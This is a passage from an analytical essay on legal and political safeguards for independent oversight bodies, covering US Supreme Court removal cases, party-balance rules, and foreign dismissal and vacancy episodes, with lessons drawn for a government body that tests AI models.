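In January, Powell disclosed that the Federal Reserve had received grand jury subpoenas about the renovation of its headquarters. Prosecutors were investigating whether he had committed fraud and lied to Congress. A judge twice quashed the subpoenas, ruling that their purpose was to make Powell cut interest rates or resign (Axios, *Powell to remain as Fed governor, denying Trump a key vacancy*, 2026).

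Trump had chosen Kevin Warsh, a former governor, as the next chair. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, vowed to block any nominee because of the investigation. Fortune (2026) reports that his opposition was enough to stall the nomination in the Republican-controlled Senate Banking Committee. On 24 April the Justice Department dropped the case and left the matter to the Federal Reserve's inspector general, according to Central Banking's *DoJ drops Powell probe, clearing way for Warsh*. Tillis withdrew his opposition two days later. NOTUS's *Tillis Greenlights Kevin Warsh’s Nomination, Accepting DOJ’s Assurances* reports that he cast the deciding vote on 29 April, when the committee approved Warsh along party lines.

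The block appears to have made the government stop a criminal investigation of the sitting chair, though it didn't change who became chair. This was an unusual use of the confirmation power, and it depended on a single senator in a closely divided committee. In September the inspector general found mismanagement of the renovation but no crimes (ABC News, *Fed watchdog finds no crimes in $2.4B building renovation, only mismanagement*, 2026).

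Powell announced on the day of the committee vote that he would stay on as a governor for a time, citing legal attacks on the institution. The prosecutor had said she would reopen the case if the facts justified it. The last chair to stay on the board after stepping down was Marriner Eccles, who gave up the chair in 1948 and left the board in 1951. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, complained that Powell's decision "flies in the face of tradition".

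Because Powell stayed, the board was full and Warsh could join only if someone else left. Stephen Miran, whom Trump had appointed the previous September, resigned the day before Warsh took over as chair on 22 May. Trump therefore still had only three appointees on the board: Warsh, Bowman and Christopher Waller. If Powell had followed custom and left, Trump could have nominated a fourth while his party still controlled the Senate.

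The other four governors are Powell and three Biden appointees: Cook, Philip Jefferson and Michael Barr. Trump is still trying to dismiss Cook, who has refused to appear before the White House committee considering her case, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). But the Democrats won the Senate in November, and Irwin (2026), in *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now*, expects them to block any replacement they consider too close to the administration. He adds that Powell, Barr and Jefferson may now feel freer to leave early, because they can trust the Senate to reject a loyalist.

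The long board term therefore protected the Federal Reserve in 2026, but only because Powell broke with custom and stayed on the board. If nobody leaves early, the next vacancy will be Powell's seat in January 2028, when Trump will still be president.

### Seats for the other party

A party-balance rule limits how many members of a board may belong to one party, usually to a bare majority. On the FTC, for example, the limit is three of five. A president can get around the rule by appointing an ally who belongs to the other party. Richard Nixon gave a Democratic seat on the communications regulator to James Quello, who had donated $1,100 to Nixon's re-election campaign. In 1976 a report for a Senate committee concluded that presidents of both parties had avoided appointing genuine opponents.

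Feinstein and Hemel (2018), in *Partisan Balance With Bite*, tested whether this was still true. They used personal campaign donations to estimate the ideology of each of 578 people appointed to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014. The scale runs from −2 for the most liberal donors to 2 for the most conservative. The table shows the average score of the appointees from each president's own party and of those from outside it.

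| President | Own party | Other party | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter (Democrat) | −0.49 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Reagan (Republican) | 0.80 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| George H.W. Bush (Republican) | 0.85 | −0.16 | 1.01 |
| Clinton (Democrat) | −0.88 | 0.75 | 1.62 |
| George W. Bush (Republican) | 0.87 | −0.83 | 1.70 |
| Obama (Democrat) | −1.02 | 0.90 | 1.92 |

The Democrats Reagan appointed were centrists, whereas those George W. Bush appointed were almost as liberal as Clinton's Democratic appointees. Feinstein and Hemel think this is mainly because the parties have sorted by ideology, leaving presidents with few qualified allies in the other party. They found no sign that the gap between the two parties' appointees was wider when the president's opponents controlled the Senate, as it should have been if Senate pressure were the main reason. Presidents also rarely used independents to get around the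 party-balance rule. Only seven of the 216 appointees from outside the president's party were independents, and most of those leaned towards the opposition.

The study could not match a fifth of appointees to any donations, and its scores include money that people gave after their appointment. More importantly, it measures what appointees believe rather than how they vote, and an opponent may still feel some loyalty to the president who appointed them.

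Party balance rules do little to delay a new president's party from gaining a majority, and can speed it up. On a five-seat commission with staggered five-year terms and no party limit, a president who serves eight years can leave five allies behind. A successor from the other party would then need three vacancies to gain a majority. If no party can hold more than three seats, the successor inherits two members of their own party and needs only one opposition seat to fall vacant. In a study of twelve agencies cited by Feinstein and Hemel, Devins and Lewis found that new presidents took 13 to 14 months on average to get a majority from their own party, but 26 months to get a majority of their own appointees.

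A party-balance rule can ensure that the body includes a member from the other party, who can dissent in public, alert the legislature and tell a court what the majority ignored. For a body that tests AI models, having one member who is free to report that the others suppressed a result could matter more than delaying a change of majority by a few months.

This works only if someone holds the seat, and a limit on one party does not oblige the president to appoint anyone from another, so three members of the president's party and two vacancies satisfy the rule. *Senate Dems press White House to fill vacancies on FDIC, NCUA* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee objected that the White House had nominated no Democrats to vacancies at the regulators for bank deposits, securities and credit unions. Members can also change their registration. After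 two Republicans on the Commission on Civil Rights became independents, George W. Bush appointed two more Republicans in 2004. The Justice Department approved, on the grounds that only the other members' affiliation on the day of the new appointment mattered.

### Whether party-balance rules are still lawful

The Justice Department argued in 1989 that party-balance rules are unconstitutional because the Constitution gives Congress only one check on the president's choice of senior officials, Senate consent. Courts have never settled the question. Two appeals courts dismissed challenges to the Federal Election Commission's party-balance rule, in 1993 and 1999, because the challengers could not show that the president would have chosen different people without it.

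*Slaughter* has reopened the issue. The law firm Morgan Lewis expects litigants to also challenge party-balance rules and fixed terms, because both are traditional features of independent agencies (*US Supreme Court Reshapes Independent Agency Removals, Carves Out Fed*, 2026). If presidents must control everyone who wields executive power, a law that makes them share that power with political opponents looks vulnerable.

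But *Slaughter* also weakens one of the main arguments against party-balance rules. Krotoszynski and colleagues, whom Feinstein and Hemel discuss, objected in 2015 to combining party balance with protection against dismissal, because it forced presidents to work through opponents they could not remove. They thought party balance alone interfered little with the president's control. On this view, the ruling makes party-balance rules easier to defend in court. It also makes them less useful, because a president can now dismiss the opposition party's members as soon as they dissent.

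## Protection against dismissal

For-cause protection has five parts: the reasons that justify a dismissal, the person who decides whether one exists, a hearing before the dismissal takes effect, a court that can review it, and a rule on whether the leader stays in post during the review. A weakness in any one of these is enough for a government to remove a leader it wants gone.

| Part | What a leader needs | How a government gets round a weak version |
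|---|---|---|
| Reasons | A short list tied to fitness for the job | It cites a loss of confidence, or an old mistake |
| Decision | Someone who must produce evidence | The minister who wants the leader out declares the case proved |
| Hearing | The charges in writing and time to answer them | It announces the dismissal first and listens afterwards |
| Court review | A judge who can ask whether the reason is genuine | The court accepts whatever reason the minister gives |
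| Position meanwhile | The right to keep working until the court rules | The leader wins after the term has run out |

Legal limits on dismissal may offer little protection if a court can award only lost pay. Suppose the head of an AI testing body earns $200,000 a year and has three years left in her term when the minister illegally dismisses her. Her case takes three years. She wins on every point and collects $600,000, but the minister has kept her out of office for the rest of her term. A favourable ruling on a single AI model could be worth far more than $600,000 to a government or a company.

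In 2026 the US government argued against several of these parts while defending President Trump's attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. Its lawyers claimed that no court could review the president's view of whether he had cause, that almost any concern about a governor's conduct or competence would count as cause, and that a dismissed governor had to leave while her case continued. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts replied that accepting any one of these arguments would in effect turn for-cause protection into at-will employment.

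### From *Humphrey's Executor* to the dismissals of 2025

For 91 years, American for-cause protection rested on a lawsuit over one commissioner's pay. William Humphrey, a former Republican congressman on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), disliked much of what the agency did and once called it "an instrument of oppression and disturbance and injury". Franklin Roosevelt wanted someone friendlier to the New Deal and asked him to resign. When Humphrey refused, Roosevelt dismissed him in a one-line letter that gave no cause, although the law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

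In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the executor. It had held in *Myers v. United States* (1926) that Congress could not make the president obtain the Senate's consent before dismissing a postmaster, so it had to explain why the FTC was different. Justice Sutherland wrote that a postmaster's job was purely executive, whereas the FTC acted partly like a legislature, by filling in the details of a general law and reporting to Congress, and partly like a court. Since its members exercised "no part of the executive power", Congress could limit the grounds for dismissing them.

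The ruling did more for later commissioners than for Humphrey, whom Roosevelt had removed two years earlier. Humphrey was also not the neutral expert that defenders of independent agencies have in mind. Justice Gorsuch notes in his 2026 concurrence that Humphrey's main qualifications seem to have been party loyalty and ties to lumber companies that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. In the leading case on agency independence, the Court therefore sided with an appointee tied to one government against the next, much as formal independence protected such appointees in the European studies.

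Within weeks of the decision, the House of Representatives relied on it to add the same protection to its bill for a labour relations board. Congress later extended the protection to dozens of other agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and he relied on the Constitution rather than any reason for dismissal in the statute. On 13 June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the NRC under Joe Biden and whose term ran until 2029. Three weeks earlier Trump had ordered the commission to license reactors faster.

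*Humphrey's Executor* was still the law, but it could no longer keep most dismissed officials in their jobs. In May 2025 the Supreme Court had let Trump exclude members of two other boards while they challenged their dismissals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court reasoned that letting a dismissed officer keep exercising executive power harms the government more than exclusion harms a wrongly dismissed officer. In September the Court let Trump exclude Slaughter too, without a written explanation, although a district court had ordered the FTC to let her work and an appeals court had refused to suspend that order. She was kept out of her job for the next nine months, even though lower courts had recognised her right to it.

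### The argument in *Slaughter*

On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Slaughter and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the majority opinion and Justice Sotomayor wrote the dissent.

Roberts starts from the Constitution's first sentence about the presidency, which gives "the executive Power" to one person. Most states then had governors who could act only with a council, and the Framers rejected that model partly because voters could not tell which member to blame. The president cannot carry out all the laws alone, so he needs officers to help, and the power they use is his. Sotomayor accepts that there is only one president but replies that this does not settle how freely he may dismiss officers. Alexander Hamilton, who argued for a single executive, also wrote that the Senate's consent would be needed to displace officers as well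 as to appoint them.

Roberts argues that the power to dismiss is part of the executive power. His main evidence is a debate in 1789, when the First Congress created the department of foreign affairs. The House struck out a clause saying that the president could remove the department's head, because the clause might suggest that the power was Congress's to give. Sotomayor points out that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment, and that Parliament had often restricted the English Crown's power to remove officers. In her view, the House debated whether the president had the power, not whether Congress could limit it. Roberts thinks these are the same question. He writes that if the power comes from the Constitution, Congress cannot reduce it, just as it cannot reduce the power to pardon.

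Most of the case depends on this disagreement. The Constitution could let a president dismiss officers when a statute is silent and still let Congress limit that power by statute. The debate of 1789 is good evidence that the president has the power when a statute is silent, but much weaker evidence that Congress cannot limit it, although Roberts can quote James Madison, who told the House that the legislature had no right to "diminish or modify" the power.

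The majority's argument is stronger when it addresses the FTC itself. The agency writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in-house and sues for penalties that have reached billions of dollars. Roberts writes that an agency carrying out a law against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". Slaughter did not dispute this. Sotomayor answers that the FTC could already investigate, make rules and bring enforcement actions in 1935, so its powers are no reason to overturn the old precedent. She adds that in 1988 the Court allowed Congress to protect an independent counsel from dismissal, even though the counsel investigated crimes by senior officials and plainly exercised executive power.

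The two sides also disagree about how much weight later practice should carry. Congress first gave commissioners this protection in 1887, and more than a dozen presidents signed laws that extended it. Sotomayor argues that this long agreement between Congress and the presidency settles a question the text leaves open. Roberts compares the practice to the legislative veto, which let one house of Congress cancel an executive decision. Congress had written nearly 300 such vetoes into law over fifty years before the Court struck them down in 1983.

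Finally, Roberts argues that officials who do not answer to the president often become more dependent on Congress, and do not become neutral experts. This is a fair warning to anyone designing an oversight body, because legislators control its budget and can summon its leaders. Sotomayor thinks Congress and the president should balance accountability against continuity and impartiality. The difficulty with her view is deciding how far Congress can go in protecting officials. Slaughter proposed that courts uphold any "reasonable" limit on dismissal, but Roberts objected that Congress could then protect the heads of most government departments from dismissal by the president.

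### What *Cook* decided

On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, a federal housing official, published a letter accusing Cook of claiming two homes as her main residence in 2021 to get cheaper loans. Within half an hour, Trump posted that she must resign. Five days later he sent her a dismissal letter saying she might have made false statements on mortgage agreements. Cook denies the allegations, according to AP's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now* (2026).

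A district court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that kept her in office while she sued, and an appeals court declined to suspend it. The government then asked the Supreme Court to suspend it, so the justices had to decide only whether the order should stay in force. On the day they decided *Slaughter*, they voted five to four to keep it in force, reasoning that the government was unlikely to win its appeal.

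The majority also held that Congress may constitutionally protect the Federal Reserve's governors from dismissal, and that courts can review whether the president had cause and keep a governor in post in the meantime. It read the statute as entitling a governor to notice and a chance to respond before dismissal, although the statute mentions neither. Congress had given governors a fixed term and allowed removal only for cause, and the Court had said in 1901 and 1903 that officers with fixed terms must have a hearing before removal. The president must explain the evidence, provide some way to answer it and set a deadline. An exchange of letters would be enough, but a social media post telling the governor to resign was not.

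The Court rejected both sides' definitions of "cause". The government wanted it to include any concern about a person's conduct, ability, fitness or competence. Cook wanted to limit it to poor performance in office or ineligibility for the post, which would have excluded anything she did before her appointment. Roberts chose a standard in between but did not fully define it. Under it, a court should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to the governor's duties, and whether the charge shows unfitness or merely helps the president get a "more congenial" replacement.

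The Court did not decide whether Cook committed fraud or whether the alleged fraud would justify her dismissal, and it did not have the mortgage documents. Roberts wrote that Trump could try again if he followed the proper procedure, which explains the White House hearing that Cook has since refused to attend. The president is both accuser and judge at such a hearing, so it is unlikely to change his mind, but it forces him to state the charge and the evidence in a form that a court can later test.

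### Whether the two rulings conflict

Justice Barrett joined the majority in *Slaughter* and dissented in *Cook*. She saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions and asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it. The Federal Reserve supervises banks and enforces rules against them, which would count as executive power under *Slaughter*. She also objected that the Court did not need to decide the constitutional question, because the government had not raised it.

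Roberts bases the exception on two early national banks, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and kept largely free of presidential control. Justice Thomas, also dissenting, replies that those banks did not officially set monetary policy or regulate other banks. They also differed in who chose their leaders. The president appoints all seven governors of the Federal Reserve, but by Roberts's own account the president appointed only five of the second bank's 25 directors, and private shareholders chose the other twenty. The president could remove those five, so the bank's independence came from how few directors he appointed, not from protection against dismissal.

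Roberts answers that the Federal Reserve need only share the early banks' principle of keeping politics out of monetary policy. He adds in a footnote that the ruling does not mean Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers remote from monetary policy. Barrett asks whether all the Fed's existing powers are close enough to monetary policy, or whether the Court has exempted them only because they are old. *SCOTUS* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jones Day, treats this as one of the important open questions.

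Justice Kavanaugh's reason for the exception is more persuasive than the historical one. He writes that leaving the Federal Reserve's status in doubt after *Slaughter* could have led a president to dismiss several governors at once and caused turmoil in the world economy. But his argument rests on consequences, and the majority had refused to let the consequences of political control decide the FTC's case. His argument also offers little protection to a regulator whose capture would do great damage without moving financial markets.

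### What the rulings leave open

The Court said it was not deciding the position of judges outside the main federal judiciary, such as those of the Tax Court. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court’s Reckless Hubris* (2026) argues that this offers little reassurance, because Roberts defines executive power so broadly that it could cover many officials who decide cases. *A President Unbound*, a *California Law Review* article, says the protection of bankruptcy judges and magistrates is also uncertain.

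Bodies that only gather information may have a better chance of keeping protection against dismissal. Roberts wrote that Congress can set up independent agencies to help with its own functions, and he cited an earlier case that contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". A body that tests AI models and reports to Congress might fit that description, but one that can fine a developer or block a model would not.

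*Slaughter* concerned principal officers, the most senior officials below the president. Jones Day notes that the ruling did not directly address lower-ranking officers or civil servants, but made it easier to argue that the president may dismiss them too. Gorsuch mentions a 2026 rule that moves tens of thousands more government posts into a category without the usual civil service protection. A testing body depends on its technical staff as well as its director, so weaker protection for staff could matter as much as the ruling on commissioners.

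Fixed terms probably survive, but they offer less protection. Roberts reads Madison as accepting limited terms for executive officers, so long as the president could remove them sooner. In *Cook* he explains that a term without protection against removal sets a maximum time in office but doesn't guarantee a minimum.

### How much changes in practice

There is a good case that *Slaughter* changes less than the opinions suggest. Presidents already appointed the members of these commissions and usually chose the chair, who runs the agency from day to day. Trump named a new FTC chair on his first day back in office, and the previous one followed custom and resigned a few weeks later. Presidents could also press agencies through the budget, and in 2025 Trump extended White House review of major regulations to many independent ones. Gorsuch observes that the Securities and Exchange Commission's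 statute doesn't protect its members from dismissal, but that the agency generally remained independent. Even Sotomayor writes that nobody can seriously doubt that the FTC's priorities shifted with each new president. She offers this as proof that presidents already had enough control, but it also implies that they had less to gain from new rules.

This argument is convincing about an agency's general direction, since a new president usually had a majority from his own party in little more than a year, but less so about individual decisions. A commissioner who agrees with the president on nearly everything may still refuse to drop a case against one of his donors, and he can now fire her for it. The old law protected all commissioners from the president, including those he had appointed. Members from the opposition party have lost even more. When the Court ruled, only two of the FTC's five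 seats were filled, neither by a Democrat.

Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, worries about what a president could do with control of all the agencies at once. He writes that a company out of favour might survive an investigation by the communications regulator, but perhaps not a hostile new FTC rule and a prosecution under securities regulations as well. Congress delegated these powers by simple majority but would find it hard to take them back, because the president can veto the attempt and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

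### Canada: a protected seat and an unprotected presidency

Linda Keen was president of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission when a reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, closed for maintenance in November 2007. The reactor stayed shut because its licence required two cooling pumps to be connected to an emergency power supply, and its state-owned operator had not connected them. The reactor made a large share of the world's medical isotopes, and hospitals began to run short. In December Parliament passed an emergency law that allowed the reactor to restart without the commission's approval.

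The natural resources minister, Gary Lunn, then wrote to Keen that he was considering whether to seek her removal as president. She defended her decisions in a long reply. The government removed her late on 15 January 2008, hours before she was due to appear before a parliamentary committee, and replaced her with a senior civil servant. Portugal's government had silenced its energy regulator in much the same way a year earlier.

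Keen challenged the decision in the Federal Court and lost in 2009. The law allowed the government to remove her as a member of the commission only for cause. But the court held that she served as president at the government's pleasure, and that the minister's letter and her reply had given her a fair enough hearing. Notice, a chance to respond and court review did not protect her presidency, because the government did not need a good reason to end it.

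The ministers believed that Keen had given too little weight to patients who needed the isotopes. Their complaint was arguable, and Parliament had agreed that the reactor should restart. But Parliament had already dealt with the shortage openly, through a temporary emergency law. Removing Keen afterwards did nothing more for patients, and it showed her successors that they could be removed for enforcing a licence.

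### Latvia: a suspension that amounted to dismissal

In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption agency detained Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the central bank, on suspicion of taking a bribe connected with a private bank. It released him but barred him from carrying out his duties. Because Latvia uses the euro, he also sat on the European Central Bank's Governing Council, which sets interest rates for the euro area.

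The statute of the European System of Central Banks allows a country to remove its central bank governor from office only if he no longer meets the conditions for the job or is guilty of serious misconduct. The governor or the European Central Bank can challenge a removal directly in the EU Court of Justice, and both did so after Latvia suspended its governor, Rimšēvičs, during a criminal investigation. Latvia argued that a suspension was not a removal. In February 2019 the court ruled that the statute also covers suspensions, since a government could otherwise use them to pressure a governor or keep him away from decisions. It found that Latvia had not produced enough evidence of serious misconduct and annulled the suspension. Rimšēvičs went back to work and left when his term ended that December.

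The remedy was strong but slow. He was away from the bank for a year, although an interim order in July 2018 let him name someone to take his place on the Governing Council. A government that wanted to keep a governor out of one critical decision could have done so in that time.

### Turkey: protection that a decree could remove

Turkey's central bank law once gave governors a five-year term and narrow grounds for dismissal. When the country moved to a presidential system in July 2018, decrees let President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appoint the governor himself and weakened these guarantees. A year later he dismissed Murat Çetinkaya, who had kept interest rates at 24 per cent, and complained that Çetinkaya had not cut them when told to. The next governor, Murat Uysal, cut them sharply and lost his job in November 2020 after the lira fell steeply. Naci Ağbal then raised rates to 19 per cent. Erdoğan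 dismissed him in March 2021, two days after the last increase, and the lira fell by as much as 15 per cent when markets reopened.

Erdoğan had dismissed three governors in less than 21 months, one for keeping rates high, one for the results of low rates and one for raising them again. No court intervened in time to protect them. The Constitutional Court annulled part of the 2018 changes only in June 2024, more than three years after Ağbal's dismissal. The fall in the lira was a faster penalty, but Ağbal was not reinstated.

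### Why protection held for Cook and Rimšēvičs

| Leader | Did the law require a reason? | Who could change that law? | In post during the court case? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humphrey, 1933 | Yes | Congress | No | His estate won back pay |
| Keen, 2008 | Not for the presidency | Parliament | No | Lost |
| Rimšēvičs, 2018 | Yes | EU member states together | No | Reinstated after a year |
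| Turkish governors, 2019–21 | Not in practice | The president, by decree | No | All replaced |
| Slaughter, 2025 | Yes, until the Court struck it down | Congress | Only briefly | Lost |
| Cook, 2025 | Yes | Congress | Yes | Still in office |

The two leaders who kept or regained their posts and the three whom Erdoğan dismissed all ran central banks. The important difference between the two groups is who controlled the rules on dismissal. Latvia's government could not rewrite the European statute, and Trump could not amend the Federal Reserve Act without Congress. Erdoğan could change the terms on which governors served and then use the new terms against them.

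Even a dismissal rule that the executive cannot change protects members only if a court will keep them in office, not just award them money. Slaughter had such a rule and won in the district court, but the Supreme Court first kept her out of office and then struck the rule down. The wording of Cook's statute was no stronger than that of the FTC's, and arguably weaker, since it says only "for cause" and lists no reasons. She kept her job because the justices believed that the Federal Reserve deserved an exception.

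Rimšēvičs also had an ally, the European Central Bank, which had its own right to sue, lawyers, money and a strong interest in the outcome. Keen had to bring her case alone. A right for a body or its board to challenge the dismissal of its head would be easy to add to a statute, and it would help most where the head cannot afford years of litigation or wants to avoid a public fight.

The wording has to cover every way of taking someone's job away. Keen's protection covered only her seat on the commission, and Rimšēvičs would have lost if the court had read the word "relieved" to exclude suspensions. A statute can close these gaps by applying the same test to dismissal, suspension and demotion from the chair.

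Strong protection against dismissal can also keep a corrupt official in office. In December 2023 a Latvian court convicted Rimšēvičs of bribery and sentenced him to six years in prison, though he denied the charges. The EU court's ruling had allowed Latvia to exclude a corrupt governor, provided it produced evidence first. A law could address both concerns by allowing a short suspension once a judge has seen the evidence, and ending it automatically unless the government proves its case by a fixed date.

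## Vacancies, acting heads and abolition

A month before the midterm elections of November 2026, the US Federal Election Commission (FEC) could not enforce the campaign finance laws. It has six seats and needs four members for a quorum, according to NPR's *The Federal Election Commission is down to 2 members*, but only two were left. President Trump had dismissed one Democratic commissioner, who says the president had no right to do so, but the Republicans who had held the other empty seats chose to leave. A government can get around rules on eligibility, terms and dismissal by leaving a post empty, filling it temporarily or closing the body.

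### Empty seats

A board with n seats and a quorum of q stops working when n − q + 1 seats are empty. The FEC stops at three empty seats, and the three-member Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees who have lost their jobs, stops at two. *Commission Quorums* (Bednar 2026) describes how that board lost its quorum in March 2025, after Trump dismissed one member and another retired. Thousands of employees whom his administration had dismissed were appealing at the time, and the board could not decide their cases until it regained a quorum that October.

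If a board has a fixed quorum, a president can stop its work by leaving it with too few members. A quorum based only on the members in office lets the board keep working despite vacancies, but it also lets a president run the board with a few allies. The FTC uses this kind of quorum, and it kept working with just two members, both Republicans.

A body that cannot act may also lose jurisdiction to other authorities. The National Labor Relations Board had no quorum for most of 2025, and several states tried to take over disputes that only the board may decide, according to JD Supra's *Legal Update*.

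The Senate can keep seats empty too. In November 2026 former Republican commissioners urged it to confirm Trump's nominees to the FEC before the Democrats took control, warning that the Democrats could block the nominees "indefinitely" (Greenwood, *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*, 2026). The Senate was due to vote on 7 December on a list of nominees whose confirmation would restore the FEC's quorum (Greenwood, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, 2026).

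### Acting heads

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, which governs acting officials, does not cover members of independent commissions. A president can therefore empty a commission without the Senate but needs its consent to refill it. In a brief to the Supreme Court in *Slaughter*, Bednar and Phillips (2025) warned that at-will removal would let presidents disable commissions whenever they liked.

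An agency with a single head is easier to take over because the president can install an acting head. An acting head can usually serve for 210 days, or 300 if the post is vacant when a new president takes office. They may also serve while a nomination is before the Senate, and for another 210 days after each of the first two nominations fails. A new president could therefore keep an acting head in place for 720 days (300 + 210 + 210), almost half of a presidential term, plus the time the Senate spends on the nominations.

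The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) shows how the time limit on acting heads can restart. CISA defends civilian government networks and is not strictly an oversight body, but it angered Trump by helping to debunk his claims that the 2020 election was rigged. By November 2026 it had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA* (2026). Trump's first nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew in April, which gave the acting director, Nick Andersen, a new 210-day period that was due to end in November.

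Starks (2026), in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*, reported two ways to keep Andersen in charge of CISA past the time limit on his acting role. Trump could nominate someone else, which would pause the time limit, or officials could change Andersen's title to "senior official performing the duties of" the director. On 9 November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, an executive at the software company Palantir. If the Senate adjourns without voting, Trump will have to nominate LoSapio again (Matishak, 2026, *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA*).

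The vacancy had causes other than hostility to the agency. Senators had held up Plankey's nomination to press other demands, and one from each party planned to block LoSapio's over his remarks about the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 (DiMolfetta, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*, 2026). Both the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees CISA praised Andersen. But CISA lost a third of its staff during the vacancy, and a think-tank expert told Starks that a confirmed director would help it argue for its priorities at the White House.

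The 1998 law also lets a president give the acting job to an official the Senate has confirmed for a different post. In February 2025 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders. He told its staff to stop almost all their work and declined its next instalment of funding. His main job was to carry out the president's wishes, so he did not have to choose between those wishes and the bureau's mandate, as an ordinary head might. CAISI's acting director also runs its parent agency.

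### Whether presidents leave posts unfilled on purpose

*Control without Confirmation* (Kinane 2019) records who held each Senate-confirmed post in the 15 executive departments every year from 1977 to 2015, excluding ambassadors, federal prosecutors and marshals. Confirmed officials held the post in 80.4 per cent of the 10,331 observations and interim officials in 10.4 per cent, while the remaining 9.2 per cent were vacancies. Kinane inferred from a president's budget requests whether he wanted a department to do more or less, taking a rise above inflation to mean more and a cut to mean less. She expected presidents to put interim officials in influential posts when they wanted more activity and to leave those posts empty when they wanted less.

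The evidence supported the prediction about interim officials more than the one about empty posts. An influential post had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of having an interim official when the president wanted expansion and 7.3 per cent when he wanted cuts, a small and only marginally significant difference. Over the whole period, the difference for empty posts could easily have been due to chance.

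Kinane's results differ before and after 1998, when Congress passed a law that was meant to restrain the use of acting officials but also let them serve much longer. Before then, influential posts were empty 13.9 per cent of the time when the president wanted cuts and 9.6 per cent when he wanted expansion. Afterwards, presidents who wanted cuts left these posts empty 3.6 per cent of the time, while their use of acting officials rose from 5.4 to 9.0 per cent. Presidents seem to have responded to the law by using acting officials where they would once have left a post empty, although Kinane warns that her data cannot prove the law caused the change.

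Opposition in the Senate does not account for most of this, because confirmed officials were no more common when the president's party controlled the chamber. However, the study leaves out independent commissions, where an empty seat can matter most, and it probably counts a post as vacant when someone is "performing the duties of" it. The published version, Kinane (2021), adds a year of data and keeps the conclusion about interim officials.

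Vacancies can also reduce a president's influence. *Strategy and Consequences of the "Broken" Appointments Process*, a Vanderbilt University dissertation, found that agencies without confirmed leaders responded less to a new administration's goals. If so, leaving a post empty is more effective for stopping an agency's work than for directing it.

### Extra seats, less money and White House review

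A government that controls the legislature can create new seats instead of waiting for a vacancy. If it has three allies on a board of seven, adding and filling two seats gives it a majority of five out of nine. In December 2011 Hungary's parliament passed a central bank law that allowed a third deputy governor and raised the maximum size of the council that sets interest rates from seven to nine. Within weeks, the European Commission started legal action over the bank's independence, and Hungary amended parts of the law in July 2012.

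A legislature can make a dispute over a body's members irrelevant by cutting off the body's funding. Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in 1967 to pass federal money to American public radio and television stations, and it approved the money two years ahead to shield them from political pressure. In April 2025 President Trump tried to dismiss three of the corporation's five board members, and the corporation sued. In July Congress cancelled $1.1 billion that it had already approved. Such a cancellation needs only a simple majority in the Senate, whereas a normal spending bill usually needs 60 votes. The corporation began to close within days, and its board voted to dissolve it in January 2026.

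The attempt to replace the board while leaving the corporation's mandate in place was much closer to political capture than the closure, which was not capture because Congress acted openly.

A government can also control a body without changing its members or budget, by requiring it to get permission before it acts. On 18 February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to send their major rules to a White House office for review, as government departments have done since 1981. The order exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks. *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (National Law Review, 2026) points out that a commissioner who refuses to comply now risks dismissal under *Slaughter*.

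There is a reasonable case for having one White House office review agencies' rules, because it can notice when two agencies' rules conflict. But a rule can stall there without anyone openly rejecting it. Research that Kinane cites found that reviews took longer when the office had no administrator, so that one vacancy can now slow down many agencies.

### Closing a broadcaster and opening it again

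Slovakia's government used several of these methods against the public broadcaster, RTVS. In December 2023 it cut the state's contribution to RTVS from 0.17 to 0.12 per cent of GDP. In June 2024 parliament voted to replace RTVS with a new body, STVR. Richter (2024), in *The Act on the public broadcaster enters into force*, reports that STVR took over all of RTVS's rights and obligations, while the law abolished the old board and dismissed the director-general. STVR therefore differed from RTVS mainly in its name, appointment rules and leadership.

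Prime Minister Robert Fico justified the change by accusing RTVS of "political bias and conflict with the government", according to International IDEA's *Parliament approves law to abolish current public broadcaster* (2024). The culture minister now appoints four of the council's nine members, and parliament elects the other five by simple majority. The government planned for an interim manager to serve for three months, but the council did not elect a director-general until May 2025, more than ten months after the launch. When the council's chair died that July, a senior culture ministry official led the council temporarily, and in April 2026 the council elected another ministry official as chair.

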